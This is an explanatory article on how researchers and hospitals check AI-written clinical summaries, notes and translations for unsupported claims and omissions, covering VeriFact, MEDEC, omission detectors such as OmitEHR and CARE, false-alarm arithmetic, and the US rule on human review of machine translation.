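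SummaC, by Laban and colleagues (2022), used entailment instead. It compared every sentence of a summary with every sentence of the source, kept the best match for each summary sentence and combined the results into one score. The method is simple and fast, but a summary sentence that merges two lines of the source may match neither of them well. A long sentence with one wrong word can also still score well.

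FActScore, by Min and colleagues (2023), made the short claim the usual unit of checking. It used language models to split AI-written biographies into claims and check them against Wikipedia. Most checkers in 2026 work the same way with newer models. Some use a small classifier trained to recognize entailment, as *Decomposed Entailment* does. Many others use an LLM judge. *Beyond Precision* (2026), for example, uses one to label each claim as supported, contradicted or not supported.

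LLM judges agree fairly well with experts on medical claims. In *MedProbeBench* (2026), GPT-4.1 decided whether references supported 200 claims from AI-written medical guidelines, and three senior medical experts judged the same claims. The model's precision was 87.3% and its recall 85.6%. Those figures probably refer to the verdict "supported", in which case the experts rejected about one in eight of the claims that the model passed.

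### VeriFact and the patient's record

A discharge summary may draw on hundreds of notes, so finding the right passage is much harder than in the woman's single page. VeriFact, a checker from Stanford, is one of the most thoroughly tested systems for this task. It splits the patient's whole record into facts, retrieves up to 50 that seem relevant to each statement in a summary, and has a language model judge the statement and explain why.

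Chung and colleagues tested it on records of 100 patients from a Boston hospital. For each patient they used two accounts of the hospital stay, one written by a doctor and one by Llama 3.1 70B. Three clinicians labeled each statement "supported", "not supported" (which included partly supported) or "not addressed", and the majority label became the standard. The first round of labeling took 25 clinicians a total of 1,618 hours.

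In one example, Llama summarized the case of a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. VeriFact found support for 27 of the summary's 30 claims. One of the unsupported claims was that doctors had put him on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. According to the nursing notes, the tube was for a planned procedure. A reader could easily have missed this error, since the man did have septic shock, which is a common reason for a breathing tube.

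The table shows the results for summaries that Llama wrote.

| Unit checked | Agreement between two clinicians | VeriFact's agreement with the clinicians' majority |
|---|---|---|
| Single claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Whole sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |

These results come from the first version of the study. In the version *NEJM AI* published in December 2025, the best configuration reached 93.2% (95% confidence interval 92.3% to 94.0%), according to Fox and colleagues. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) describes the data released with that version, which cover nine judge models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek series in 54 configurations. The top configuration would probably do slightly worse on new statements, because it was picked as the best of 54.

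Chung and colleagues suggested in the first version of their paper that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician. The comparison is unfair to the clinicians, because two people who both make mistakes agree with each other less often than either agrees with the right answer. If clinicians chose between only two labels and made mistakes independently, 88.5% agreement between them on single claims would mean that each was right about 94% of the time. For whole sentences, the figure would be about 92%. By this rough estimate, VeriFact is about as good as one clinician at checking sentences and somewhat worse at checking single claims.

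Most of the disagreement among clinicians concerned statements that at least one of them thought lacked support, which are the statements a checker most needs to identify. When at least one clinician had labeled a statement "not supported", pairs of clinicians agreed only 31% to 34% of the time. If three clinicians split two to one, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so these figures are about what two-to-one votes would produce. For "not addressed", agreement ranged from 31% to 51%.

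VeriFact was also poor at distinguishing the two negative labels and assigned "not supported" too often. This matters little if a clinician reviews every flagged claim.

High overall agreement doesn't prove that a checker finds errors. In the case of the man with the infected bile duct, software that passed every claim would have agreed with VeriFact's own verdicts 90% of the time. A hospital should ask a supplier how many unsupported claims its checker caught and how many supported ones it wrongly flagged.

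VeriFact did worse on the doctors' own summaries, where its best agreement was about 79% even with the two negative labels combined. The doctors had talked to patients and read notes that the research database lacked, so the record didn't contain everything they wrote. A true detail that a clinician adds from memory to an AI's draft could also be missing from the record. VeriFact also treats the record as correct, so an old misdiagnosis can support a new false claim.

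Discharge instructions are also difficult to check because an instruction can't be true or false as written. About 20% of the sentences from doctors' summaries had this problem because they were fragments, questions, instructions or vague statements. A checker has to treat "Take apixaban 5 mg twice a day" as a claim about what the doctor ordered, as *DischargeBench* does.

### Tests with planted errors

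Another way to test a checker is to plant errors in clinical text and count how many it finds. For *MEDEC*, Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024) assembled 3,848 texts, each either correct or containing one error. They made most of them by inserting right or wrong answers into cases from medical exams. The other 488 were real notes from hospitals in Washington State, and medical students altered half of them. The errors concerned diagnoses, treatments, drugs, other decisions about care, or the organism causing an infection.

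MEDEC gives the checker no source, which limits what it can show about faithfulness. In one text, a young man collapses while playing baseball, and a checker needs medical knowledge to notice that the note gives the wrong heart disease for his symptoms. But if an AI changed the woman's apixaban from 2.5 mg to 5 mg, the new dose might look reasonable to a checker that couldn't see the doctor's page.

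Two doctors who reviewed part of the test set were right 80% and 72% of the time about whether a text contained an error. The table shows how two models from late 2024 performed on all 925 test texts. The first two columns are calculated from the accuracy and error counts that Ben Abacha and colleagues report.

| Model | Faulty texts flagged | Correct texts flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
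| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63% | 22% | 70% |
| o1-preview | 95% | 62% | 67% |

Although the two models have similar accuracy, the first misses more than a third of the faulty texts, while the second catches nearly all of them but also flags most of the correct ones.

*MedErrBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of test to ten types of error and to Chinese and Arabic. The benchmark contains 2,506 texts, according to *MedGuards* (2026), which describes a newer error-detection system. In English, Doubao-1.5 correctly judged whether a text contained an error in 77.9% of cases, and GPT-4o in 59.6%. Models often flagged an error without locating it, which leaves a nurse to search the whole text. In Chinese, GPT-4o gave the right overall verdict for 63% of texts but identified the right sentence in only 20.5%.

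The labels in such tests can also be wrong. Reviewers found problems in about 12% of the Arabic texts, including outdated procedures and inappropriate corrections. In English, 7.5% of test items had the wrong label, mostly because of confusion between similar types of error.

Newer models probably score higher. Both collections are still in use, and *Medmarks* (2026), a large set of medical tests for AI, includes MEDEC. But more than half of MEDEC's texts contain an error, far more than a checker is likely to see in ordinary work.

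### Why most flags may be false

When errors are rare, even an accurate checker produces mostly false alarms. Asgari and colleagues found that 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes were unsupported. Suppose a checker catches 90% of unsupported sentences and has a false-alarm rate of 5%, meaning that it wrongly flags 5% of the supported ones. In 10,000 sentences:

- 147 are unsupported, and the checker flags about 132 of them.
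- 9,853 are supported, and the checker flags about 493 of them.

Share of flags that are real = 132 ÷ (132 + 493) = 21%

Almost four out of five flags are false, although the checker classifies nearly 95% of all sentences correctly. The table shows how the share of flags that are false varies with the checker and with how common errors are.

| Unsupported sentences | Share of them caught | False-alarm rate | Share of flags that are real |
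|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47% | 90% | 5% | 21% |
| 1.47% | 99% | 5% | 23% |
| 1.47% | 90% | 1% | 57% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 67% |
| 50% | 90% | 5% | 95% |

Catching almost every error barely increases the share of flags that point to real errors, whereas cutting false alarms to 1% nearly triples it. The last row shows why a checker can look much better in a test where half the items are wrong than it will on a ward.

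*MExAS* (2026), a test of how thoroughly AI searches collections of documents, has a more realistic share of texts with errors. It combines part of MEDEC with other exam-based notes so that only 4% of the 4,676 texts contain an error. If the two models from 2024 kept their MEDEC rates on this mix, only about 11% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's flags and 6% of o1-preview's would mark actual errors.

The checker with 90% detection and 5% false alarms would still save work for a doctor with 20 notes to sign. At 29 sentences per note, the average in the study by Asgari and colleagues, the notes would contain 580 sentences. The checker would flag about 36 for the doctor to read closely, which is much more realistic than reading all 580 that way. About 8 of the flagged sentences would be real errors, and the checker would miss about one more.

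The doctor may learn to dismiss flags because most are false. Asgari and colleagues judged 44% of unsupported sentences to be major errors, so only about three of the 36 flags would concern something that could change the patient's care. Showing the relevant source passage beside each flag would help the doctor reject false alarms faster. A hospital could also show flags about doses, allergies and negations first, or set the checker to flag less often, though the checker would then miss more errors.

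### When the checker resembles the writer

The calculation assumes that a checker catches 90% of the errors the writing model makes. A checker that catches 90% of errors planted by people may catch fewer of the model's own. If the writing model and the checker come from the same developer, they have often learned from much of the same text with similar methods. If that training biases both toward 5 mg of apixaban over 2.5 mg, the writing model may write the wrong dose and the checker may miss it.

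Ben Abacha and colleagues give an example of related models making the same mistake. In a case about a woman with anaemia and heartburn, the planted error was the choice of a stool test instead of an endoscopy. Five OpenAI models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-preview and o1-mini) all instead flagged the sentence saying she had received iron and vitamin B12, and removed the vitamin B12. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also missed the error, but it judged the text correct. This is only one case, and GPT-4 made a different mistake with another prompt.

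The broader evidence is indirect. In the first version of VeriFact, the same Llama model wrote the summaries, split them into claims and judged the claims, yet its judgments agreed with clinicians' about as often as clinicians agreed with each other. A checker can therefore still be useful when it shares a model with the summarizer. But that version used only Llama as the judge, so we can't tell from it whether a different model would have caught more of Llama's errors. The later data include verdicts from several model families on the same Llama summaries, which would allow a direct test.

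A model doesn't always favour its own work. In the census by Fox and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 rejected most of the errors it had proposed itself, while GPT-5.5 accepted more of them. Since the two models differ in general strictness, this doesn't show which is better at catching errors by a related model, but it does suggest that a hospital can get a different opinion from a second family of models.

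Using models from several families doesn't help if none of them has access to the evidence. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku rate how verifiable the citations were in AI answers about rare diseases. When the models weren't given information on which cited papers existed, their ratings reflected how plausible the citations looked. A checker from any family needs the doctor's original page, because a wrong dose of apixaban can look just as plausible as the right one.

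## Detecting omitted information

A checker that starts from the AI's summary can't find what the summary leaves out. If the whole summary for the woman going home with apixaban were "Do not take ibuprofen", its support score would be 100%, because the doctor's page supports that instruction. To find an omission, a checker has to start from the source and decide which parts belonged in the summary.

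Researchers have worked much less on detecting omissions than on detecting additions and distortions, although omissions are usually the more common error in AI notes. They can also do serious harm. *dont ignore omissions* (Reiter, 2026) cites a study in which language models gave potentially seriously harmful responses in 23% of medical cases, and 76% of those were errors of omission.

### Important and not covered

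*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) and *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) each describe a detector developed at Stanford. Both define an omission as an item in the source that is important enough to belong in the output but that the output does not cover. A paraphrase counts as coverage. The table applies this definition to a summary that mentions the apixaban and the visiting hours but not the blood test or the parking.

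| Line on the doctor's page | Important? | Covered? | Omission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take apixaban 5 mg twice a day | Yes | Yes | No |
| Have a blood test for your kidneys in one week | Yes | No | Yes |
| Price of parking | No | No | No |
| Visiting hours | No | Yes | No |

For a full translation only coverage matters, but for a summary someone or something also has to judge importance.

Checking for omissions can't replace checking for additions and distortions. An omission check tests whether everything the doctor wrote appears in the AI's version, so it would miss an invented line about paracetamol.

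### Planting a single error in each note

The cheapest way to look for omissions is to ask an LLM judge whether anything is missing. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (August 2026) report that this works badly. The study is a companion to their census of three commercial scribes. Their employer, Composo, sells evaluation tools, and one of the two best-performing methods is their own design. They have released the test notes, prompts and judges' verdicts.

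Fox and colleagues needed notes that were certain to be missing a known fact. Researchers often treat a clinician's reference note as complete and score the AI's note against it. To check whether this was safe, the team compared 98 clinician-written reference notes, from two public collections of mock consultations, with the transcripts. All 98 differed from their transcripts in at least one material way. The British notes averaged 10.7 material discrepancies each and the American notes 7.1. The most common discrepancy was a missing fact. Some notes also overstated the doctor's certainty, such as one that recorded "i think you've got a little contusion" (a bruise) as a definite diagnosis.

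The figure of 100% depends partly on a strict standard. A single language model did the audit, and the British notes are brief by design. But the audit found 7 to 11 discrepancies per note, so the reference notes are a poor basis for grading an AI even if the model was wrong about half of them. A study that relied on these notes could penalize an AI for including a fact that the doctor forgot, and would miss anything that both the AI and the doctor left out.

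Fox and colleagues therefore built their answer key from the transcripts. A language model that saw none of the notes listed the facts each consultation established, and other models audited the list. In a test on consultations the team had written itself, this process recovered 646 of the 650 facts the human authors had listed. The team then corrected each note against its list of facts to produce a clean version, and planted one error in a copy of that version.

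This gave 500 pairs of notes, 298 with an omission and 202 with an addition or distortion. Five of the omission pairs came from consultations the team had used to develop prompts, so the main results exclude them.

Removing a fact was difficult because clinical notes repeat information. About a third of the facts in the clean notes appeared in more than one place, and 44% of the attempts to remove every trace of a fact failed a later check. The team also built pairs in which part of the removed fact, or a full restatement of it, remained elsewhere in the note.

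### Judges that score close to chance

The eight judge designs combined three choices. The prompt asked either about faithfulness alone or about both faithfulness and completeness. The judge gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and it answered either once or eight times with the answers combined. All eight designs used the same GPT model, with no extra reasoning before it answered.

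Fox and colleagues measured performance in two ways. The paired score shows how often a judge rates the flawed note below its clean twin:

paired score = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × ties) ÷ all pairs

A judge that can't tell the notes apart scores 0.5. One design ranked 27% of the omission pairs correctly and gave both notes the same rating in another 63%. Ties count as half, so its paired score was 0.27 + 0.315, or about 0.585.

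A hospital never has an error-free version of the same note for comparison, so it needs to know how often the judge flags a flawed note when shown only that note, and how often it flags an error-free one. The table gives both rates for four of the eight designs.

| What the judge checked and how it answered | Paired score: additions and distortions | Paired score: omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
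|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, yes or no, once | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Faithfulness and completeness, yes or no, once | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Faithfulness and completeness, yes or no, eight times | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Faithfulness and completeness, score, eight times | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Across all eight, paired scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for additions and distortions but from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. The judges that flagged about 40% of the notes with an omission also flagged about a third of the clean notes. The design with the best paired score flagged notes with an omission barely more often than clean notes, and the difference could be due to chance.

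A Gemini model showed the same weakness in paired scores when the team tested it with two of the eight prompts, scoring 0.95 and 0.96 for additions and distortions but 0.55 and 0.68 for omissions. It did somewhat better on single notes. With the prompt that asked for a completeness score, it flagged 19% to 21% of the notes with an omission and only 1% to 4% of the clean ones, which no design using the GPT model achieved. The team couldn't switch off Gemini's reasoning, so the improvement may come from the extra reasoning rather than the model family. Either way, the near-chance results on single notes come from one model under one set of conditions and don't show that all LLM judges have the same limit.

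### Why better prompts weren't enough

Asking the judge about completeness, asking it for a score and asking it eight times each raised the paired score slightly, but none of these made it useful for checking a single note. The prompt for Composo's production judge included the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line lowered detection from 16.4% to 13.1%, while replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised detection to 25.6%. All three versions flagged 12.1% of clean notes, above the 10% that the team considered tolerable.

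The team also used software that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. None of the improvements held up on consultations the software had not used.

Fox and colleagues attribute these failures to the question. A judge can check a sentence by looking for support in the transcript, but "is anything missing?" gives it no sentence to check. They take this idea from *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), which tested it outside medicine. Fu and colleagues gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asked which lines were missing. The texts were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code.

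A simple program could find every missing line by comparing the two texts line by line. The best models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored only about 70% on F1, a measure that combines the share of missing lines a model found with the share of its answers that were right. Three models had F1 scores of about 99.5% when finding Harry Potter lines that the researchers had inserted into poems, but between 30% and 74% when finding lines missing from poems.

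The proposed cause lies in *attention*, the mechanism that determines which parts of its input a language model uses for each word it writes. It works by matching numerical "keys" attached to each piece of text in the input, and a deleted line has no key. When Fu and colleagues put a marker reading "missing line" at each gap, average scores rose from 67% to 83% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 36% to 52% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 40% to 62% for Llama 4 Maverick.

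That result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker also showed the models where to look, which would help any reader. The models are also more than a year old. The test is useful mainly because it rules out some other explanations. The models struggled even though nobody had to decide which lines were important and the wording of the remaining lines was unchanged.

### Listing the facts and checking each one

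The markers aren't available for a real summary, since someone who knew where the gaps were would already have found the omissions. What did help in Fox and colleagues' study was to turn the question around, so that the judge looked for facts instead of gaps. Their own version has four steps:

1. A model lists the clinically material facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. Another model removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest. A fact is critical if an error about it could change care or create a safety risk.
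3. A judge decides, for each fact, whether the note contains it.
4. Software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

For the woman's page, step 3 would be to check whether the summary mentions that she needs a kidney test in a week, which is a question with a definite answer.

The other method does much the same in a single prompt, which the prompt-rewriting software had produced earlier in the study. The prompt tells the judge to list the facts before checking them. It did poorly at first because the judge had no room to write out the list, but it worked once the team let the judge reason at length. The judge flags any note that it scores below 10 out of 10 in at least two of three runs.

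| | Four-step method | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Notes missing a critical fact flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Paired score for additions and distortions | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| What a flag shows | The missing fact and its grade | A score below 10 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.05 |

The single prompt and the four-step method are both clear improvements on the eight designs, but they still miss most of the notes with an omission. The single prompt finds more of these notes and costs less, but a doctor who sees its flag knows only to reread the note. With the four-step method, the doctor can learn what to check, such as whether the note records an allergy to clindamycin, an antibiotic. Its paired score of 0.66 shows that it needs a separate check for additions and distortions.

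The list accounts for only part of the improvement. When the team gave an ordinary judge the list of facts but asked for one overall score, its paired score for omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact, in a simpler version of the four-step method, raised it to 0.79. The final step also affects how many omissions are found, because with about 38 facts per note, one missing fact barely changes the average. Clean notes covered 95.3% of their facts, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%. On a subset of the notes, flagging any missing critical fact found 20.6% of the omissions, while flagging notes whose average fell below a cut-off found 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

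The team built the test in the same way that the four-step method works, by listing facts from transcripts, which could explain why the method won. That explanation is less likely because a cruder recipe, which used different prompts and a different model to list the facts, earned a similar paired score on the same notes. A physician reviewed ten notes on which the four-step method and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the four-step method every time. However, the physician was one of the study's authors, and no independent clinician has labelled the omissions in the test.

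### Facts that survive somewhere else

Both methods usually miss the omission when a fact is left out of its proper section but appears elsewhere in the note. For example, if the scribe omits a penicillin allergy from "Allergies" but mentions it in the plan, a judge that searches the whole note will find that mention and pass the note. Of the 57 notes with this kind of omission, the four-step method flagged none and the single prompt flagged four.

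Whether these should count as omissions is debatable, since the information is still in the note. But in about 90% of these pairs the surviving mention was under a different heading, so a doctor who looked only at the allergy list would miss it. Without these 57 notes, the four-step method's detection rate would be about 31% and the single prompt's about 44%. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section of a note separately, but they haven't tested this.

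### From planted errors to real notes

The rates in the table come from notes that were complete apart from one planted error. Fox and colleagues also ran both methods on 261 real notes from their census, 87 of which had a verified omission. With the original settings, the four-step method flagged 52% of those 87 notes and 22% of the others. The single prompt flagged 85% and 44%, respectively. Real notes leave out more facts, so both methods raised far more flags. Some of the false alarms may have been real omissions that the census missed.

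After the team reset the single prompt's cut-off for these notes, it flagged 32.2% of the notes with an omission and 5.2% of the others. In the census, 15.4% of notes had an omission. At those rates, among 1,000 notes:

- 154 have an omission, and the prompt flags about 50 of them.
- 846 have none, and the prompt flags about 44 of them.

Just over half of the flags would be correct, compared with 21% in the earlier example of a checker for unsupported sentences. But about 104 notes with an omission would go unflagged. A hospital could use such a tool to find some omissions, but would still need to check unflagged notes.

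### Learning importance from past summaries

A consultation may establish about 40 facts, but the notes from a hospital stay contain hundreds of sentences, most of which don't belong in a summary. OmitEHR, published in 2026, learns which sentences matter from summaries that doctors wrote before language models were widely used.

Lin and colleagues compared the notes from 5,000 admissions to a large academic hospital (2.9 million sentences) with the "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary where the doctor describes the stay. GPT-5-mini labelled each sentence in the notes as stated directly in the doctor's account (6%), reflected indirectly (31%) or left out (64%). The researchers then trained a much smaller model to predict which sentences a doctor would use, based on each sentence's wording, its position, the type of note it came from and how often other notes repeat it.

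For a new patient, this model ranks every sentence in the notes. A large language model then checks whether the AI's summary covers the top 100. In the researchers' notation, where S is the set of source sentences and B is the AI's summary:

candidate omissions = TopK(S; f_sal) ∩ {s in S : f_cov(s, B) = 0}

Here f_sal is the predicted importance of a sentence, and TopK keeps the K sentences with the highest values (K = 100 in this study). The coverage label f_cov is 2 if the summary states the sentence directly, 1 if the summary reflects it indirectly and 0 if the summary doesn't cover it. The symbol ∩ means that a candidate must meet both conditions, so the kidney test would be a candidate if it ranked in the top 100 and the summary didn't mention it.

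Two clinicians reviewed candidate omissions from 25 summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each summary, they saw the ten highest-ranked candidates from OmitEHR and the ten highest-ranked from a rival system that used GPT-5-mini to judge importance. They did not know which system had produced each list.

| Result | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini judging importance |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions per summary confirmed by at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
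| Omissions per summary confirmed by both | 2.84 | 0.68 |
| Summaries with an omission confirmed by both | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

The count of omissions that both clinicians confirmed is more reliable, and it favours OmitEHR even more strongly. It also suggests that nearly every one of these AI summaries left out something both clinicians considered important. The clinicians saw no decoys, such as sentences the summary already covered, so the study can't show how readily they would have confirmed any plausible candidate. It also can't show what share of all omissions OmitEHR finds, because nobody read the full notes to count them.

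OmitEHR checked a summary in under 20 seconds, at a cost of $0.03 or $0.13 depending on the model that checked coverage. Lin and colleagues calculate that having the same language model also judge importance would cost 5.6 to 6.7 times as much. The difference was smaller between the systems the clinicians reviewed. The competing system used GPT-5-mini for importance and the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro for coverage, and by the paper's figures it cost about $0.26 per summary, twice as much as OmitEHR. Labelling the 5,000 admissions added a one-time cost of $678.

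### Are past habits a good guide?

Doctors' summaries also omit things, so a model trained on them may learn to ignore whatever doctors tend to forget. If doctors at one hospital rarely mention test results that are still pending, OmitEHR will rank those results low, and AI summaries that omit them won't get a warning. The layout of the discharge summary may also mislead the model. If the woman's kidney test usually appears in a separate list of follow-up appointments, its absence from the narrative would look like evidence that the test doesn't matter.

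The clinicians' review partly answers this objection. They judged candidates on clinical grounds, not by what earlier doctors had written, and confirmed 56% of OmitEHR's candidates and 33% of the rival's. Doctors' past habits therefore seem to be a better guide than GPT-5-mini to many of the facts doctors want to see. But the review could not test the most worrying case, facts that doctors habitually leave out, because these would rarely reach the top ten candidates that the reviewers saw.

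A hospital could cover some of these gaps by giving the software a fixed list of items to always check, such as allergies, stopped medicines and pending tests. The list would not depend on past habits, but someone would have to write it and keep it up to date.

### Other ways to decide what matters

*MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) splits a conversation between a doctor and a patient into facts, finds those missing from the summary of the patient's history, and measures how much each one matters to a simulated list of possible diagnoses. An earlier version, *Extrinsically-Focused Evaluation of Omissions in Medical Summarization*, also groups the facts into those that support a diagnosis and those that count against it. This gives a reason for each importance grade, and the researchers report broad agreement with clinical experts. The method suits a patient's history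 better than discharge instructions. The woman's doctor already knows her diagnosis, so leaving out her kidney test or the ibuprofen warning might not change the list, but either omission could harm her.

CARE relies on a language model to judge importance but limits how many omissions go undetected. GPT-5-mini rates each source sentence five times for importance and for coverage, and the software highlights the sentences that pass a threshold on both. A hospital chooses the average share of omissions it will accept missing, such as 15%. The software then tests pairs of thresholds on documents with known omissions, and uses a pair only if it meets the target with 95% confidence. When Bedi and colleagues instead set the importance threshold first and then added one for coverage, the share of missed omissions rose to between 19% and 50%. When they set both together, CARE found 89% to 92% of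 omissions in five collections of documents. It highlighted 26% of the sentences in radiology reports and 29% in consultations, but 62% to 72% in the three collections of longer documents. For one set of discharge summaries, a doctor would have to look at about 236 of 359 sentences, which defeats much of the purpose of a summary.

The guarantee also depends on who labels the omissions. GPT-5 supplied the labels, but when two clinicians labelled some of the consultations, CARE missed 7% of omissions by one clinician's labels and 21% by the other's. In a small trial, three clinicians completed 75 reviews with or without CARE. With CARE, the share of omissions brought to their attention rose from 50% to 79% and reviews took no longer, but that figure counts everything CARE highlighted, whether or not the clinician acted on it. The share that clinicians highlighted themselves rose only from 50%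 to 60%, which could be chance, and their edits reduced omissions by similar amounts with and without CARE, according to an automated check.

EmbedKDECheck, which Oukelmoun and colleagues published in 2025, looks for omissions without judging their importance. According to Lin and colleagues, it converts the source and the summary into numbers that represent their meaning, then uses kernel density estimation, a statistical method, to find regions of the source that the summary doesn't cover. This takes little compute and could suit translations. In a summary, however, the method would flag a missing parking price as readily as a missing blood test.

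### How far graders agree on importance

A detector can only be as reliable as the judgements of importance behind it, and graders often disagree. Researchers usually report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the OmitEHR review, the two clinicians agreed on 72% of OmitEHR's candidates, compared with about 51% expected by chance, so kappa was 0.43. They agreed on slightly more of the rival's candidates (74%), but kappa was only 0.18 because both clinicians rejected most of those candidates, which raised the agreement expected by chance to 68%.

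Language models also disagree when they have no written standard. Fox and colleagues had two generations of one model family grade 171 details as critical, supporting or peripheral, and kappa was 0.18. Of the 52 details that one model called supporting, the other called 37 critical. The team then wrote a rubric for grading details by whether an error would change what a clinician does, then whether it would remove a safety net, and then whether it would weaken the note as a record. With the rubric, two models from different families graded 683 details with a kappa of 0.66. The rubric may not explain all of the improvement, because the graders and most of the details had also changed. In a comparison closer to the original one, kappa was 0.50 to 0.56.

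People can apply the rubric fairly consistently. A clinician with no other role in the study graded 12 findings from the census, matching the existing grades on 9 and differing by one grade on the other 3. But consistent grades can still be wrong. One model called 64% of details critical with the rubric, compared with 51% without it. When the physician on the team graded ten facts that the four-step method had treated as critical, he at first agreed that only one was critical, then agreed on six after considering the context.

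A rubric for discharge instructions could settle some cases in advance, for example by classifying every follow-up test as critical. Every grader would then count the woman's blood test as an omission. The hospital's clinicians would still have to agree on that rule and on which details are not critical, since a summary that had to include everything would be no shorter than the full page.

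## What human reviewers catch

Automated checks still miss many errors, especially omissions, so hospitals rely mainly on a person to read the AI's output before anyone acts on it. The clinician who signs the note checks an AI scribe's work, and in the United States a federal rule often requires a qualified translator to review machine translations. How many errors these reviewers catch depends heavily on what they can compare the output with.

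### The US rule on machine translation

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the US health reform law of 2010, bars health programs that receive federal money from discriminating by national origin, which includes discriminating against people with limited English. The regulation, set out in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, lets hospitals use machine translation, but the result "must be reviewed by a qualified human translator" if any of these conditions applies:

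- The text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

The discharge instructions for the woman taking apixaban meet the second condition, because a wrong dose could cause a bleed or a stroke. The lawyer Nguyen (2026) writes in *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services* that many healthcare documents are likely to meet at least one of the conditions. A nurse who speaks Spanish wouldn't necessarily count as a qualified translator.

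The rule doesn't require human review of every machine translation. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) declined a request to add that requirement when it revised the regulations in 2024, and it didn't require hospitals to tell patients when they use machine translation. In a letter that December, HHS accepted that in an emergency a translator might have to check the text afterwards. Nguyen calls this exception narrow. The translator must still review the text "as soon as practicable", and the hospital should warn the patient that it may contain errors.

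The translation rule has survived two recent legal changes. In March 2025 an executive order made English the official US language and revoked earlier orders on language access, but Section 1557 remains in effect, as KFF's *Designating English as the Official Language of the United States* explains. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down only the gender-identity parts of the 2024 regulations. HHS announced on 1 June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections against national-origin discrimination. The rule was still in the published regulations on 20 July 2026, and HHS doesn't appear to have changed it since.

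Hospitals may not always follow it. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Language Access for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026) examined hospitals and food assistance programs, and lists overreliance on machine translation among the recurring problems. It recommends that federal agencies ensure appropriate quality controls for machine translation and AI. Staff probably use machine translation partly because professional translation is slow. According to Martos and colleagues, a professional translation may take 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional circumstances but more commonly takes several days, which is too long for a patient going home the same day.

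It is less clear how the rule applies to speech. Nguyen says the review requirement also covers interpreting, but the regulation refers only to translations, texts and documents. Nobody can check an app's spoken translation before the patient hears it. For conversations, the separate duty to offer a qualified interpreter is more relevant.

### Clinicians checking drafts they can read

For AI scribes, too, NHS England and the MHRA rely on clinicians to approve each note. A signature establishes who is responsible for the note, but it doesn't show that the clinician compared each line with what the patient said.

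A clinician who was in the consultation can check the note against memory. They should notice errors such as the physical examinations that two scribes in Fox and colleagues' census invented for telephone consultations. If they miss the error and sign the note, later readers will assume the findings were observed. A clinician who reviews a summary of somebody else's notes has no such memory and must check it against the chart.

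In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and had primary care physicians review the drafts. Most of the physicians missed critical errors, according to Medical Economics.

Fox and colleagues found that physicians caught omissions at roughly the same rate as objective errors. Automated judges, by contrast, detect additions and distortions far better than omissions. A doctor may notice a missing warning because they know what such a reply usually contains, but that knowledge would help less with a missing detail specific to one patient.

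Doctors might catch more errors in a summary with its source beside it than in a reply to a patient, because a restatement is easier to check. But they would probably still miss a lot. In a small trial of CARE, a tool that detects omissions, clinicians working without it missed many omissions.

Careful reading is also harder in ordinary work than in a study. At the error rate doctors reported for the commercial scribe at the University of California, a doctor who signs 20 notes a day would have to find about one potentially serious error among several hundred sentences.

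### What editing shows about review

Even if doctors miss most planted errors, they edit AI drafts heavily in practice. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies published between 2023 and 2025. In trials with real patients, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they used. The drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies. Time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt that the drafts reduced their burden.

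A larger 2026 analysis also casts doubt on the time savings. A Dartmouth-led team examined more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care clinics. They concluded that AI drafts may not consistently reduce clinicians' workload and could sometimes add editing work, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health.

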